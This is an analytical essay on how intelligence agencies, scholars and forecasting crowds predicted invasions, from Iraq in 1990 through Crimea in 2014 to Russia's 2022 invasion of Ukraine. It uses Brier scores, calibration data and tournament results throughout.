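On 5 August 1990, three days after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which the CIA had failed to predict, the agency told President Bush that Iraqi forces were massing to attack Saudi Arabia. When asked how soon they could attack, its director answered "now". American troops began to arrive within days, and Iraq did not attack Saudi Arabia that year. It is uncertain whether Saddam ever intended to. The US government took very little risk by assuming the worst, because it wanted troops in Saudi Arabia anyway to put pressure on him.

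In early October 1994 Saddam sent two Republican Guard divisions back towards Kuwait. He was demanding an end to the sanctions the UN had imposed in 1990, so a bluff was again the obvious explanation. This time President Clinton did not wait to find out whether it was one, and within days he ordered an aircraft carrier, hundreds of combat aircraft and thousands of soldiers to the Gulf and put many more on alert. Iraq announced on 10 October that it would withdraw, and five days later the UN Security Council told it not to reinforce the south again.

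Clinton's decision to send a large force was reasonable even if he thought an invasion unlikely. The United States had ignored a real threat in 1990 and had seen the consequences of waiting. It now had equipment stored in the region and allies who would accept its troops, so even a small chance of repeating the Gulf War justified a deployment. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the deployment deterred an attack or whether Iraq had intended only a show of force.

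### Iraq's weapons, from too little to too much

The clearest swing from one error to the other concerned Iraq's weapons. In September 1990 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee estimated that Iraq would need at least three years to make its own material for a nuclear bomb unless it had significant foreign help, though a crash programme might produce one untested weapon sooner. After the war, UN inspectors found a much larger and more advanced nuclear effort than the committee had described. Analysts had assumed that Iraq would use only one method of enriching uranium. But the same inspectors thought that British assessments had overstated Iraq's chemical and biological capabilities.

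By October 2002 American agencies were making the opposite mistake about the nuclear programme. They stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also said that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb within the decade, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told President George W. Bush that the case was a "slam-dunk", according to Jewish World Review. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, their search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

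The 2004 British review led by Lord Butler gives direct evidence that the earlier surprise contributed to the later one. It found that "over-reaction to previous errors" tended to colour assessments, and that worst-case estimates could become accepted wisdom once they lost their caveats. But analysts also erred for other reasons. They had little fresh information because inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. A defector had fabricated claims about mobile weapons laboratories. Saddam had hidden weapons before and went on behaving as if he had something to hide, partly because he wanted Iran to think so. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that analysts could reasonably believe that Iraq had such weapons, but should not have been so certain.

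### How overcorrection works

After failing to warn of an invasion, an agency can lower the probability at which it issues a warning, or it can raise the probabilities it assigns to invasion. The two responses look alike to outsiders. Suppose the agency's analysts face 100 crises, of which 10 end in invasion, and their probabilities are well calibrated.

| Analysts' estimate | Crises | Invasions |
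|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 |
| About 1% | 70 | 1 |

If the agency warns only when the estimate is at least 50%, it gives 10 warnings, half of which come true, and misses 5 invasions. After a serious miss, an inquiry tells it to warn earlier, so it begins to warn at 20%. Its analysts know no more about anyone's intentions than before, but the lower threshold cuts missed invasions from 5 to 1 and raises false alarms from 5 to 21.

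The change is worthwhile if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, because the agency has caught 4 more invasions but raised 16 more false alarms. Sending troops to Kuwait in 1994 did little harm compared with a missed invasion. The same willingness to warn did far more damage in 2002, when a false alarm about Iraq's weapons helped to start a war.

Raising the estimates themselves is harder to defend. If analysts start giving 50% to crises they used to put at 20%, their average Brier score on those 20 crises worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, and officials can no longer tell the dangerous cases from the very dangerous ones. The 2002 weapons estimate looks more like this, because it left readers far more certain than the evidence justified. A minister who is told only that analysts now warn more often can't tell which of the two changes they have made.

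### Tetlock and Mellers's ping-pong

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers gave the best-known account of these swings, which they called accountability ping-pong, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). Critics blamed American agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency punished for one kind of error will try hardest to avoid repeating it, and the easiest way is to risk more of the opposite error. Tetlock and Mellers argued that critics rarely ask whether the agency could have reduced both kinds of error, because nobody tracks accuracy over many forecasts.

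The cases since 1979 only partly support this theory. The assessment of Iraq's weapons fits it well, and an official inquiry confirmed the mechanism. The alarm over Poland in December 1980 came a year after the failure over Afghanistan, as the theory would predict. But analysts also had evidence from real Soviet preparations and a spy on the Polish general staff, so they would probably have raised the alarm even without the earlier failure. The false alarm didn't make them noticeably more reluctant to raise another, since they were worried about a Soviet invasion again within four months. Their surprise at martial law had more to do with watching the Soviet army instead of the Polish one.

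Other false warnings do less to explain the misses that followed them. CounterPunch's *The Costly Failures of Intelligence* (2024) lists Afghanistan among the misses under Carter, and lists the Soviet combat brigade that his administration announced in Cuba in 1979 among the false warnings. Embarrassment over the brigade, which had been there for years, is a weak explanation for analysts' caution about Afghanistan that December, because the CIA had already judged a large intervention unlikely in March, months before the announcement. The same objection applies to Israel's alarm of spring 1973 as an explanation for its surprise that October.

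Britain had too few people watching for an invasion before both the Falklands and Kuwait, and it did not overcorrect in between. The Franks report had described how few people were watching Argentina. Seven years later, a small group of military analysts covered the entire Gulf, and a single diplomat ran the Foreign Office's Iraq desk. A post-war report recommended wider coverage, but the government cut the defence intelligence staff instead. Staff cuts and forgotten lessons explain the repeated mistake better than blame does.

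Alternation between misses and false alarms is also weak evidence by itself. If the two were equally common and came in random order, an error would follow one of the opposite kind half the time. With so few cases, a historian could find a convincing swing in almost any sequence. The same caution applies when the same charge comes up over Taiwan after 2022.

The theory also concentrates on agencies, but part of the failure in 1990 lay with the officials they advised. Allen gave a clear warning, with a numerical probability, eight days before the invasion, and it changed very little. Pressing analysts to warn more often would not have helped much, because officials already had a warning and preferred the assurances of Mubarak and King Hussein. A published record comparing Allen's earlier forecasts with those of his colleagues might have given Baker some reason to trust him over them, but Allen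 had none. Tetlock and Mellers proposed to create such records by scoring analysts on large numbers of questions. Invasions are too rare to supply enough questions, so most would have to be about other events, and success on those would help only if it carried over to predicting decisions to go to war.

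## Forecasting tournaments and the seizure of Crimea, 2005–2021

Philip Tetlock had been tracking the accuracy of forecasts by academics and commentators since the 1980s, but not those by intelligence analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, noted that American intelligence agencies did not systematically check how accurate their estimates were, so nobody could tell whether the famous failures were typical. The agencies still changed their methods after each failure. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argued that influential insiders had chosen these methods by common sense, without testing them, and that some of the methods may make analysis worse.

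### Tetlock's political experts

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He usually offered them three outcomes, such as no change, more of something or less of it, asked for the probability of each, and later checked what had happened.

The average expert did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance. Outcomes that experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts were no more accurate about their own specialities than about other subjects, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Experts beat undergraduates, but even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and simple statistical models did better.

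Tetlock found that people who relied on one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, were less accurate than those who drew on many, whom he called foxes. Israel's "conception" of 1973 was a typical hedgehog's idea. Its believers kept it when the evidence changed, partly because it had worked for years.

### The tournament that produced the superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Each question had a deadline. For example, the volunteers forecast whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011 and who would be the next pope. They could change their answers as news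 came in.

Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, counted 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on the tournament's 303 usable yes-or-no questions. People made these forecasts between 1 and 549 days before the questions closed. The forecasts were well calibrated on the whole, with confidence about 3 percentage points too high.

Each year the Good Judgment Project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. Most stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not explain. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. They were also more open-minded and spent more time thinking about their forecasts and updating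 them. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy.

The project also gained a lot from how it combined forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. In the version Martin used, a combined probability p becomes p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5), so 70% becomes 78%. This makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence, because when many people each reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%.

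The same formula turns 10% into less than 4%. That may be right for most questions, but it is risky for invasions, because a government that would take precautions at 10% might do nothing at 4%. If the forecasters all based their 10% on the same satellite photographs, their agreement adds no evidence to justify lowering it.

### Canadian intelligence analysts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 Canadian government intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts recorded a probability for each forecast on a scale from 0 to 10 in internal drafts, but the finished reports omitted these numbers. Two outside experts judged the outcomes.

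The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas someone who always gave the base rate would have scored 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 20% for those of Tetlock's best experts. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts as a group were underconfident, especially on difficult or important questions.

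These results are impressive, but the comparison with Tetlock's experts isn't quite fair. Tetlock wrote his own questions, while the Canadian analysts were scored on judgements they chose to include in their reports, after managers and colleagues had reviewed them. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, although counting them raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Their follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

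A base-rate score of 0.240 means that the events happened about 40% or about 60% of the time. Invasions are much rarer. For events that happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always answered 10% would score 0.09, so the analysts' score of 0.074 is weak evidence of how well they would predict invasions alone.

At least one of the forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied concerned an invasion, or something close to it. An analyst judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two unnamed countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes showed that making the analysts' forecasts more extreme could correct their underconfidence, but this correction turns every 1 in 10 into zero. It improves average accuracy across 1,514 forecasts, most of them about other things. However, a minister who read "zero" instead of "1 in 10" would not see a risk that could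 justify a precaution. Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

Much of superforecasters' fame comes from the claim that they were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. David Ignatius reported the claim in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post column dated 1 November 2013. He cited an unnamed participant in the project and published no scores.

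The closest thing to published evidence is a later study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market on a classified network, open only to American intelligence analysts. On 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

The scores behind that percentage were about 0.15 for the project and 0.23 for the market. The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so for yes-or-no questions these figures are twice the Brier scores used in this report. The gap is about as large as that between a forecaster who always gives the right answer a 73% probability and one who always gives it 66%. This advantage is useful, though it sounds smaller than "30% better".

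Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler both worked for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They accept that Goldstein never compared superforecasters with analysts. The winning method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure probably came from another source.

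*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a forum post by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022), reviews the evidence and attributes part of the gap to how the two sides combined their forecasts. Some of the project's volunteers traded in their own prediction market and did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

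The classified market was a poor stand-in for ordinary intelligence work. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, pointed out that its users were volunteers who chose their own topics and learned how accurate they had been, whereas most analysts write on assigned subjects and get no scores. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner tried to compare the market with written intelligence reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018). Because the reports rarely gave numbers, five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.188 compared with 0.252 for the reports.

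Mandel noticed that the five readers had given their own forecasts before opening the reports, and that these forecasts scored 0.194, about as well as the market. The reports also scored worse when worse forecasters interpreted them. Stastny and Lehner may therefore have measured how hard it is to extract a number from a vague report, a problem Sherman Kent had discovered in 1951.

Goldstein's comparison supports the narrower claim that a good method of combining many people's forecasts can beat a small market of analysts on a broad mix of questions, but it is weak evidence that classified information doesn't help. Intercepted messages would add little to a forecast of an election or a bond yield, but they could add a great deal to a forecast of an invasion that a few people are planning in private. Gartzke's argument about war implies the same. Martin nevertheless repeated the stronger claim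 in 2026, that the project had been more accurate than professional analysts with classified information.

### How many questions were about invasions

The supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues) lists about 340 questions from the tournament's first three seasons. Ten of them, or 3%, were about whether a military force would "invade" or "enter" somewhere. Three of those ten concerned Iran, and most of the others concerned Syria or Israel. A few more questions covered whether China would seize a disputed reef or island, and one covered whether Iran would blockade the Strait of Hormuz before 2014.

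Some of the ten questions also counted firing across a border, so they were not strictly about invasions either. The list does not include outcomes, but nine of the ten stayed open until their deadlines, which normally means the event had not happened. The other, about foreign forces attacking or entering Syria, closed on 3 October 2012, the day Turkey shelled Syrian positions after mortar fire killed five people in a Turkish town.

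Those seasons therefore probably contained no question that was resolved by an invasion. A forecaster who gave every invasion question a 1% chance would have scored very well. The results can show whether forecasters raised false alarms about invasions, but not whether they would have predicted a real one. Good scores on elections and exchange rates are some reason to trust a forecaster on invasions, but nobody had tested how strong a reason they are.

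### The poll before Crimea

In February 2014 protesters in Kyiv drove out Ukraine's Russian-backed president, Viktor Yanukovych. Russia's Black Sea Fleet leased its base at Sevastopol in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula with an ethnic Russian majority. Before dawn on 27 February, armed men without insignia took over the Crimean parliament. Russian forces soon controlled the peninsula, and Russia annexed it on 18 March.

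For *TRIP Snap Poll I*, Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues (2014) wrote to all 2,805 international relations scholars they could identify at American universities, and 908 responded between the evening of 24 February and midnight on 27 February. One question was "Will Russian military forces intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine?"

| Scholars | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
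| All who answered | 13.9% | 57.5% | 28.6% |
| International security specialists | 15.6% | 61.2% | 23.1% |
| Eastern Europe and Russia specialists | 12.6% | 58.3% | 29.1% |

The published table lists 27 members in the last group, but the percentages fit 127, so the table is probably missing a digit. If so, 16 of the Russia specialists said yes, about two fewer than if they had matched the average. The political science site Good Authority analysed the same data and found that specialists did slightly better than others, perhaps because it also counted people whose second speciality was Russia. In both analyses, knowing the region made hardly any difference, as in Tetlock's study.

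Theoretical schools differed a little more. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, did better than liberals, who put more weight on trade, law and institutions, and constructivists, who emphasise ideas and norms. Scholars who belonged to no school did best, and those at the 25 top-ranked universities did worst. These groups were small, however. Among liberals and constructivists, 15% of the 87 who studied international law and organisations foresaw the intervention (about 13 people), compared with 7% of the other 150 (10 or 11 people). Good Authority also points out that conspiracy theorists, who expect a military intervention in every crisis, would have looked like excellent forecasters in this poll.

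The New Republic put the poll on its list of the year's worst predictions. That is a little harsh, because a yes-or-no answer isn't a probability. A scholar who thought there was a 40% chance of intervention should have answered no. If every scholar had thought that, the poll would have shown no one expecting intervention, even though a 40% chance would have been a serious warning. Because the pollsters didn't ask for probabilities, we can't tell whether the 520 who said no were nearly certain or only thought intervention less likely than not.

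About 55% of the scholars in the poll thought that attention to the Winter Olympics, which Russia was hosting at Sochi, had restrained it from becoming more involved in Ukraine. The Games had ended on 23 February, the day before the poll opened. Most of the scholars still expected Russia to stay out, a forecast that is harder to defend because most also thought the Games had been holding it back.

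American intelligence officials' public statements were no more accurate. On 26 February two officials told CNN that military intelligence saw "no immediate indication" of preparations for an attack, and the next day another told The Daily Beast there was no reason to think the Russian movements were more than exercises. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained afterwards that Russia should not have been able to take Crimea before Washington knew about it.

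The tournament had no forecast to compare with theirs. In February its organisers had asked whether Yanukovych would leave office, whether Ukraine would declare a state of emergency and whether Russia would buy more Ukrainian bonds. The first questions about Russian troops in Ukraine opened on 5 March, six days after armed men had taken the Crimean parliament. Superforecasters might have given a good probability if asked, but the question writers apparently hadn't thought a Russian seizure worth asking about.

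After the crisis had begun, readers of an economics blog entered a smaller contest to predict how it would develop. A year later, Econlib's *Scoring Your Ukraine Predictions* (2015) marked their predictions on six points. The average score was −0.29, and the winner got 2 out of 6. The winner had correctly predicted that Russia would secure Crimea or had already done so.

### Why the usual signs were missing

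An army invading across a border usually has to bring up troops, fuel, ammunition and field hospitals. Russia's seizure of Crimea counts as an invasion under the definition used here, but it required little of this preparation. Russia already had thousands of troops in Crimea, a short drive from the places they were to seize, and the lease allowed it up to 25,000, so reinforcements could look routine. The new government in Kyiv was only days old, and its forces in Crimea hardly resisted.

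On 26 February 2014, Russia announced a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in its western and central regions. The exercise gave analysts an innocent explanation for unusual military movements and drew attention to Ukraine's land border with Russia, far from Sevastopol.

A lack of preparations is reassuring only if the invasion would need them. In the earlier illustration, a large mobilisation came before 80% of invasions and in 2% of other years, so seeing no mobilisation cuts a 20% chance of invasion to about 5%. If only 10% of seizures from an existing base follow a large mobilisation, seeing none cuts the chance from 20% to only about 19%. The officials who saw no sign of an offensive may have read the photographs correctly, but the photographs were of almost no use for predicting this kind of operation.

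The better evidence was political: Ukraine's pro-Russian president had fallen, the Olympics were over, and crowds in Sevastopol were calling for Russian protection. Vladimir Putin later said that on the morning of 23 February he had given the order to start returning Crimea to Russia. If so, he had already made the decision when the scholars gave their predictions, and a spy might have learned of it over the next four days.

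Kimberly Marten, a political scientist, told Forbes that nobody could have seen the crisis coming, because Putin had taken a big risk for a small gain. Russia already had great influence in Ukraine and a lease on Sevastopol until 2042. Thatcher said something similar about the Falklands, and Marten's argument has the same weakness. The lease was only worth having if Ukraine's new government honoured it, and someone in Moscow who expected Ukraine to cancel it would have seen more to gain from seizing Crimea and more to lose from waiting.

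### The larger invasion expected in 2014

After Russia seized Crimea, there were fears that it would invade the rest of eastern and southern Ukraine, and this time there were many visible preparations. In early April, NATO's military commander, General Philip Breedlove, estimated that Russia had about 40,000 troops near the border and said they could achieve their objectives within three to five days.

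One question in the tournament was whether Russian armed forces would invade or enter the cities of Kharkiv, Donetsk, or both before 1 May. It stayed open until its deadline, so the answer was presumably no. Instead, armed men took over government buildings across the Donetsk region. Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, led the group that seized the town of Sloviansk on 12 April. In August, when Ukrainian forces were close to defeating the separatists, regular Russian units crossed the border and beat the Ukrainians at Ilovaisk. Moscow denied that its soldiers were there.

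Someone who had warned in April of a Russian invasion of eastern Ukraine was therefore wrong about the date and the scale, but right that Russian troops would come. A forecaster who in March gave a 5% chance of an invasion by 1 May would have scored very well, and could easily have drawn too broad a conclusion from that score. The question covered only eight weeks, and the score was not evidence of what Russia would do if its allies in the east began to lose, which is what mattered in August.

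Western governments learned from 2014 that Putin would accept consequences that seemed too severe to them. They also learned to watch for soldiers without insignia, and planners spent much of the next few years on what they called hybrid warfare, a mixture of covert force, propaganda and local proxies. That was a sensible response to Crimea, but Crimea had been easy to take covertly because Russian troops were already there, most of its people were ethnic Russians and the Ukrainian state was in disarray. Hardly anywhere else had all three features, so an analyst who expected the next invasion to look like Crimea was generalizing from a single case.

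### The build-up of spring 2021

In late March 2021 Russia again began to move troops towards Ukraine and into Crimea. By mid-April most estimates put the force at around 100,000, and NATO's secretary general called it the largest build-up since 2014. The American command in Europe raised its alert level to warn of a potential imminent crisis. William Burns, the director of the CIA, told senators on 14 April that the force could provide the basis for a limited incursion. Like many of the warnings from 1950 onwards, his statement described what the army could do but not how likely it was to do it.

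On 13 April 2021 President Biden telephoned Putin and proposed a summit. On 22 April Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that the exercises had achieved their aims and that the troops would return to their bases by 1 May. Many did, but they left a lot of heavy equipment behind.

Biden's offer of a summit may have persuaded Putin to stop, in which case the warnings helped to prevent a war. Or Putin may have wanted only to frighten Ukraine and get Washington's attention, and the summit would then have been his reward. He may also have been rehearsing an invasion. The public evidence fits all three explanations. If massing troops had won him a meeting with the American president, analysts had some reason to treat the next build-up as weaker evidence of an invasion, because he now had another motive for massing troops.

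They had less reason to conclude that Russian build-ups end in withdrawal. An estimate from Laplace's rule depends heavily on which build-ups an analyst counts. Counting only those of spring 2014 and spring 2021 gives two build-ups and no invasion, which puts the chance that the next one ends in invasion at 1 in 4. But Russian troops also gathered at the border in the summer of 2014, and some of them crossed it. Including that case makes one invasion in three build-ups and raises the estimate to 2 in 5, though even 1 in 4 was high enough to justify many precautions.

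The equipment Russia left near the border also made it harder to warn of a later attack, because tanks already in place don't have to travel by rail past people with cameras, and their crews can join them in days. An analyst who counted only the soldiers leaving in May 2021 would have concluded that the danger was falling, even though the tanks left behind had shortened the time Russia needed to attack.

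## Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 2022

The Intercept (2022) reported that American analysts had realised what Russia left near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 would help it mobilise quickly later. Russian troops gathered again in the autumn, and on 24 February 2022 they invaded from the north, east and south. American and British intelligence had warned of a large attack for months, while the French, German and Ukrainian governments doubted that it would come. Many who correctly predicted the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Kyiv held, and Russia gave up trying to capture it about five weeks after invading.

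### What each group expected, October 2021 to February 2022

The first signs of the invasion came from a large exercise that Russia held with Belarus in September 2021. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, reports that American military analysts noticed the exercise's unusual size and make-up. British officials grew worried afterwards because important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition, according to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024).

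In mid-October 2021, President Biden's advisers described the Russian plan to him, using intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. Forces from the north would take Kyiv in a few days, Russian military intelligence would get rid of President Volodymyr Zelensky, and Moscow would install a friendly government. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, expected the attack in winter, when the ground would be frozen and easier for tanks to cross.

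Most of the table below comes from Jones and Gustafson and colleagues. The crowd figures come mainly from *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), a page on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast world events. The other crowd figures come from the commentator Richard Hanania, who posted Metaculus' odds alongside his own, and from the blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Period | American and British intelligence | France and Germany | Ukraine's government | Scholars, crowds and markets |
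|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Russia is planning a huge attack on several fronts | Leaders find an invasion implausible | | |
| November | Large invasion likely; Americans brief Zelensky and NATO | Russia's force is too small to occupy Ukraine | Zelensky is sceptical; his military intelligence chief expects an attack in January or February | |
| December | Up to 175,000 troops could attack early in 2022; Putin has not decided | Unconvinced | Worried about panic | Metaculus 35% (12th); scholars' poll opens (16th) |
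| January 2022 | CIA director gives Zelensky details of the plan (12th); officials think an attack on the 20th likely | German intelligence chief: no decision yet | Zelensky calls the build-up psychological pressure | Metaculus 52% (18th), 44% (31st); superforecasters mostly lower; 56% of scholars expect some use of force |
| 1–17 February | Attack likely around the 16th or 17th | Unconvinced | Commanders expect the main attack in the Donbas, in the east | Metaculus 49% (2nd), 65% (12th), 60% (16th) |
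| 18–21 February | Biden is "convinced" Russia will attack within days | Some doubts remain | Zelensky's circle still suspects a bluff | Metaculus 75% (19th), 83% (21st) |
| 22–23 February | Full-scale attack about to begin | German chief reportedly says it won't happen; French military intelligence changes its mind on the last evening | Foreign minister tells Zelensky to prepare for war | Metaculus 89%; Insight Prediction 78% |

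US officials correctly predicted the attack and its main routes, but several of their dates passed without an invasion. They had thought 20 January likely, and President Biden told allies that the attack could come on 16 February. With a deadline of 17 February, both forecasts would have been scored as false alarms. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, was convinced that publishing American intelligence had delayed the invasion, which would mean the warnings themselves made the early dates wrong. That is possible, but slow preparations would explain the delay equally well.

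American officials also disagreed about whether Putin had decided to invade. According to Jones, the CIA's director, William Burns, returned from Moscow in early November believing that Putin had decided. In December Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Putin had not. The agencies published no probabilities, so Brier scores can't be used to compare their accuracy with that of the crowds.

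Ordinary people seem to have followed their own governments' assessments. In *Daily Survey* (2022), a poll of 1,000 Americans taken on 24–26 January, 62% thought it very or fairly likely that Russia would invade Ukraine within two years. Three days before the invasion, only 35% of Ukrainians expected it, according to a poll mentioned in *Predicting a global catastrophe*, a forum post about how various groups forecast the war.

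### The scholars' poll

In 2014, only 14% of American international relations scholars expected Russian forces to intervene in Ukraine. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues asked scholars for *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (2022) whether Russia would use military force in the next year, either against Ukrainian forces or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. They first reported 362 answers, given between 16 December and 27 January, in an article on Common Dreams (2023). The poll closed on 31 January with 378 answers.

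| Scholars | Yes | No | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count, 362 answers | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| Final count, 378 answers | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| 60 regional specialists | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The poll's question covered much more than a full invasion. Ukrainian soldiers had been fighting Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas since 2014, so the answer would have been yes even if Russian troops had only fired a few shells at Ukrainian trenches there. A scholar who saw a 70% chance of some use of force, and a one-in-three chance that any such force would be a full invasion, would have answered yes while giving a full invasion only a 23% chance. The poll therefore can't show how many scholars expected a full invasion.

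The pollsters also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and about half chose 7 or more. These ratings aren't probabilities either, and the published figures combine people who said yes with those who said no.

The regional specialists' figures come from *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The post treats their answers as roughly a 60–40 forecast and finds that they did much worse than two Washington Post reporters, who had published the American warning with maps and troop numbers on 3 December. But as in 2014, the share of people who said yes isn't a probability. The comparison with the reporters is fairer, because their story had been out for almost two weeks when the poll opened, and 40% of the specialists still said no or didn't know, even though the question was very broad.

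### Metaculus, the superforecasters and Insight Prediction

Metaculus produced two forecasts from the same volunteers. The community prediction was the median of their answers, and the Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good records. As far as the sources show, the figures in the table are community predictions. A commenter on *Predicting a global catastrophe* pointed out that the weighted forecast was still below 50% when the median passed that level in mid-January. On 18 February the median was 79% and the weighted forecast was 65%, for Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.12. The weighted forecast did worse this time because the people with the best records were more doubtful, though it may still do better over many questions.

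The Metaculus community's forecast slipped back below 50% around the end of January and dipped again in mid-February, according to readings taken by Hanania and Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus later described the forecast as steadily increasing, and the five figures it listed do rise each time, but the dips fell between the dates it chose. Someone who had waited for the forecast to stay above 50% would have had about two weeks' notice instead of five.

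American intelligence influenced the crowd's forecasts. Another forecasting site opened its question on 10 December, a week after the Washington Post story, and began the background text with the American report of 175,000 troops. The archived page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), gives a final forecast of 89% from 174 people. These forecasters also had satellite pictures and Russian statements, but much of their task was to judge whether to believe the Americans. With only public information, they judged this better than the French and German governments did.

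Few figures are public for the superforecasters, the top performers from Tetlock and Mellers's tournament. Commenters on *Predicting a global catastrophe* compared charts and concluded that superforecasters had given lower probabilities than Metaculus for nearly the whole period, although they raised theirs faster at the end. Different deadlines may explain part of the gap. On Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the superforecasters' company, Nick-Nolan (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of invading by 31 May. The Metaculus question ran until the end of the year, which justifies a somewhat higher probability. The Good Judgment question closed as the invasion began, so its final 100% was hardly a forecast.

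The sites also defined an invasion differently. The RAND archive's question required at least 50,000 troops with Russian insignia, but it would have resolved to Yes even if they had entered only separatist-held land. Good Judgment Open offered separate answers for an invasion of the Donbas alone and a wider one. The difference mattered on 21 February, when Putin recognised the two separatist regions as independent and many people thought he might stop there.

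On the eve of the invasion, the price on Insight Prediction, a new real-money prediction market, implied a 78% chance that it would happen. The market's founder, the economist Douglas Campbell, apologised for the price in a post quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). One large trader had bought most of the No shares, and perhaps all of them by the end. Campbell had also bought too many No shares by offering to trade on both sides, and he did not sell them until the outcome was obvious. Only a handful of people had traded on the question, although they had traded nearly $400,000. Anyone who thought an invasion was 95% likely could have bought Yes shares at 78 cents with an expected profit of 17 cents each, but too few people did so to move the price.

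A price of 78% was a decent forecast. Its Brier score was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for Metaculus's 89%, and either probability was high enough to justify almost any precaution. Campbell's explanation is more worrying than the price itself, because one stubborn person can set the price in such a small market.

Scores on a single invasion can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Hanania's forecasts were 12 to 18 percentage points above Metaculus's on all four dates he listed, so he scored better each time. Someone who always put the risk of war 15 points above the crowd's estimate would have done as well here, but would have lost to the crowd in every crisis that passed without war. Hanania published his reasons, which is some evidence that he wasn't just an alarmist. The winner of Astral Codex Ten's 2022 contest, which had 508 entrants, described something closer to a gamble.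 He thought others were underrating the chance of an invasion, so he raised his forecasts on several related questions, such as inflation, above what he believed. He expected that without an invasion he would have done much worse than average.

### Why agencies that saw the same troops disagreed

French military intelligence had followed the build-up since the September exercise. Satellite pictures let it count tanks about as well as the Americans could, so the French and the Americans disagreed mainly about what Russia intended to do with them.

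The Americans had better access to Russian plans. US officials said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained "extraordinary detail". They warned allies of an attack but withheld most of the evidence, because leaks might have exposed their sources. In November, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked for details of the attack he was being told to prepare for and got none.

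Moscow did not pass its war plans to the field commanders who had to carry them out, and soldiers arriving near the border did not know that they were probably going to war. This puzzled the Americans too. An intelligence service with contacts lower down in the Russian army but no sources near Putin could have listened to sincere officers and wrongly concluded that nothing was planned.

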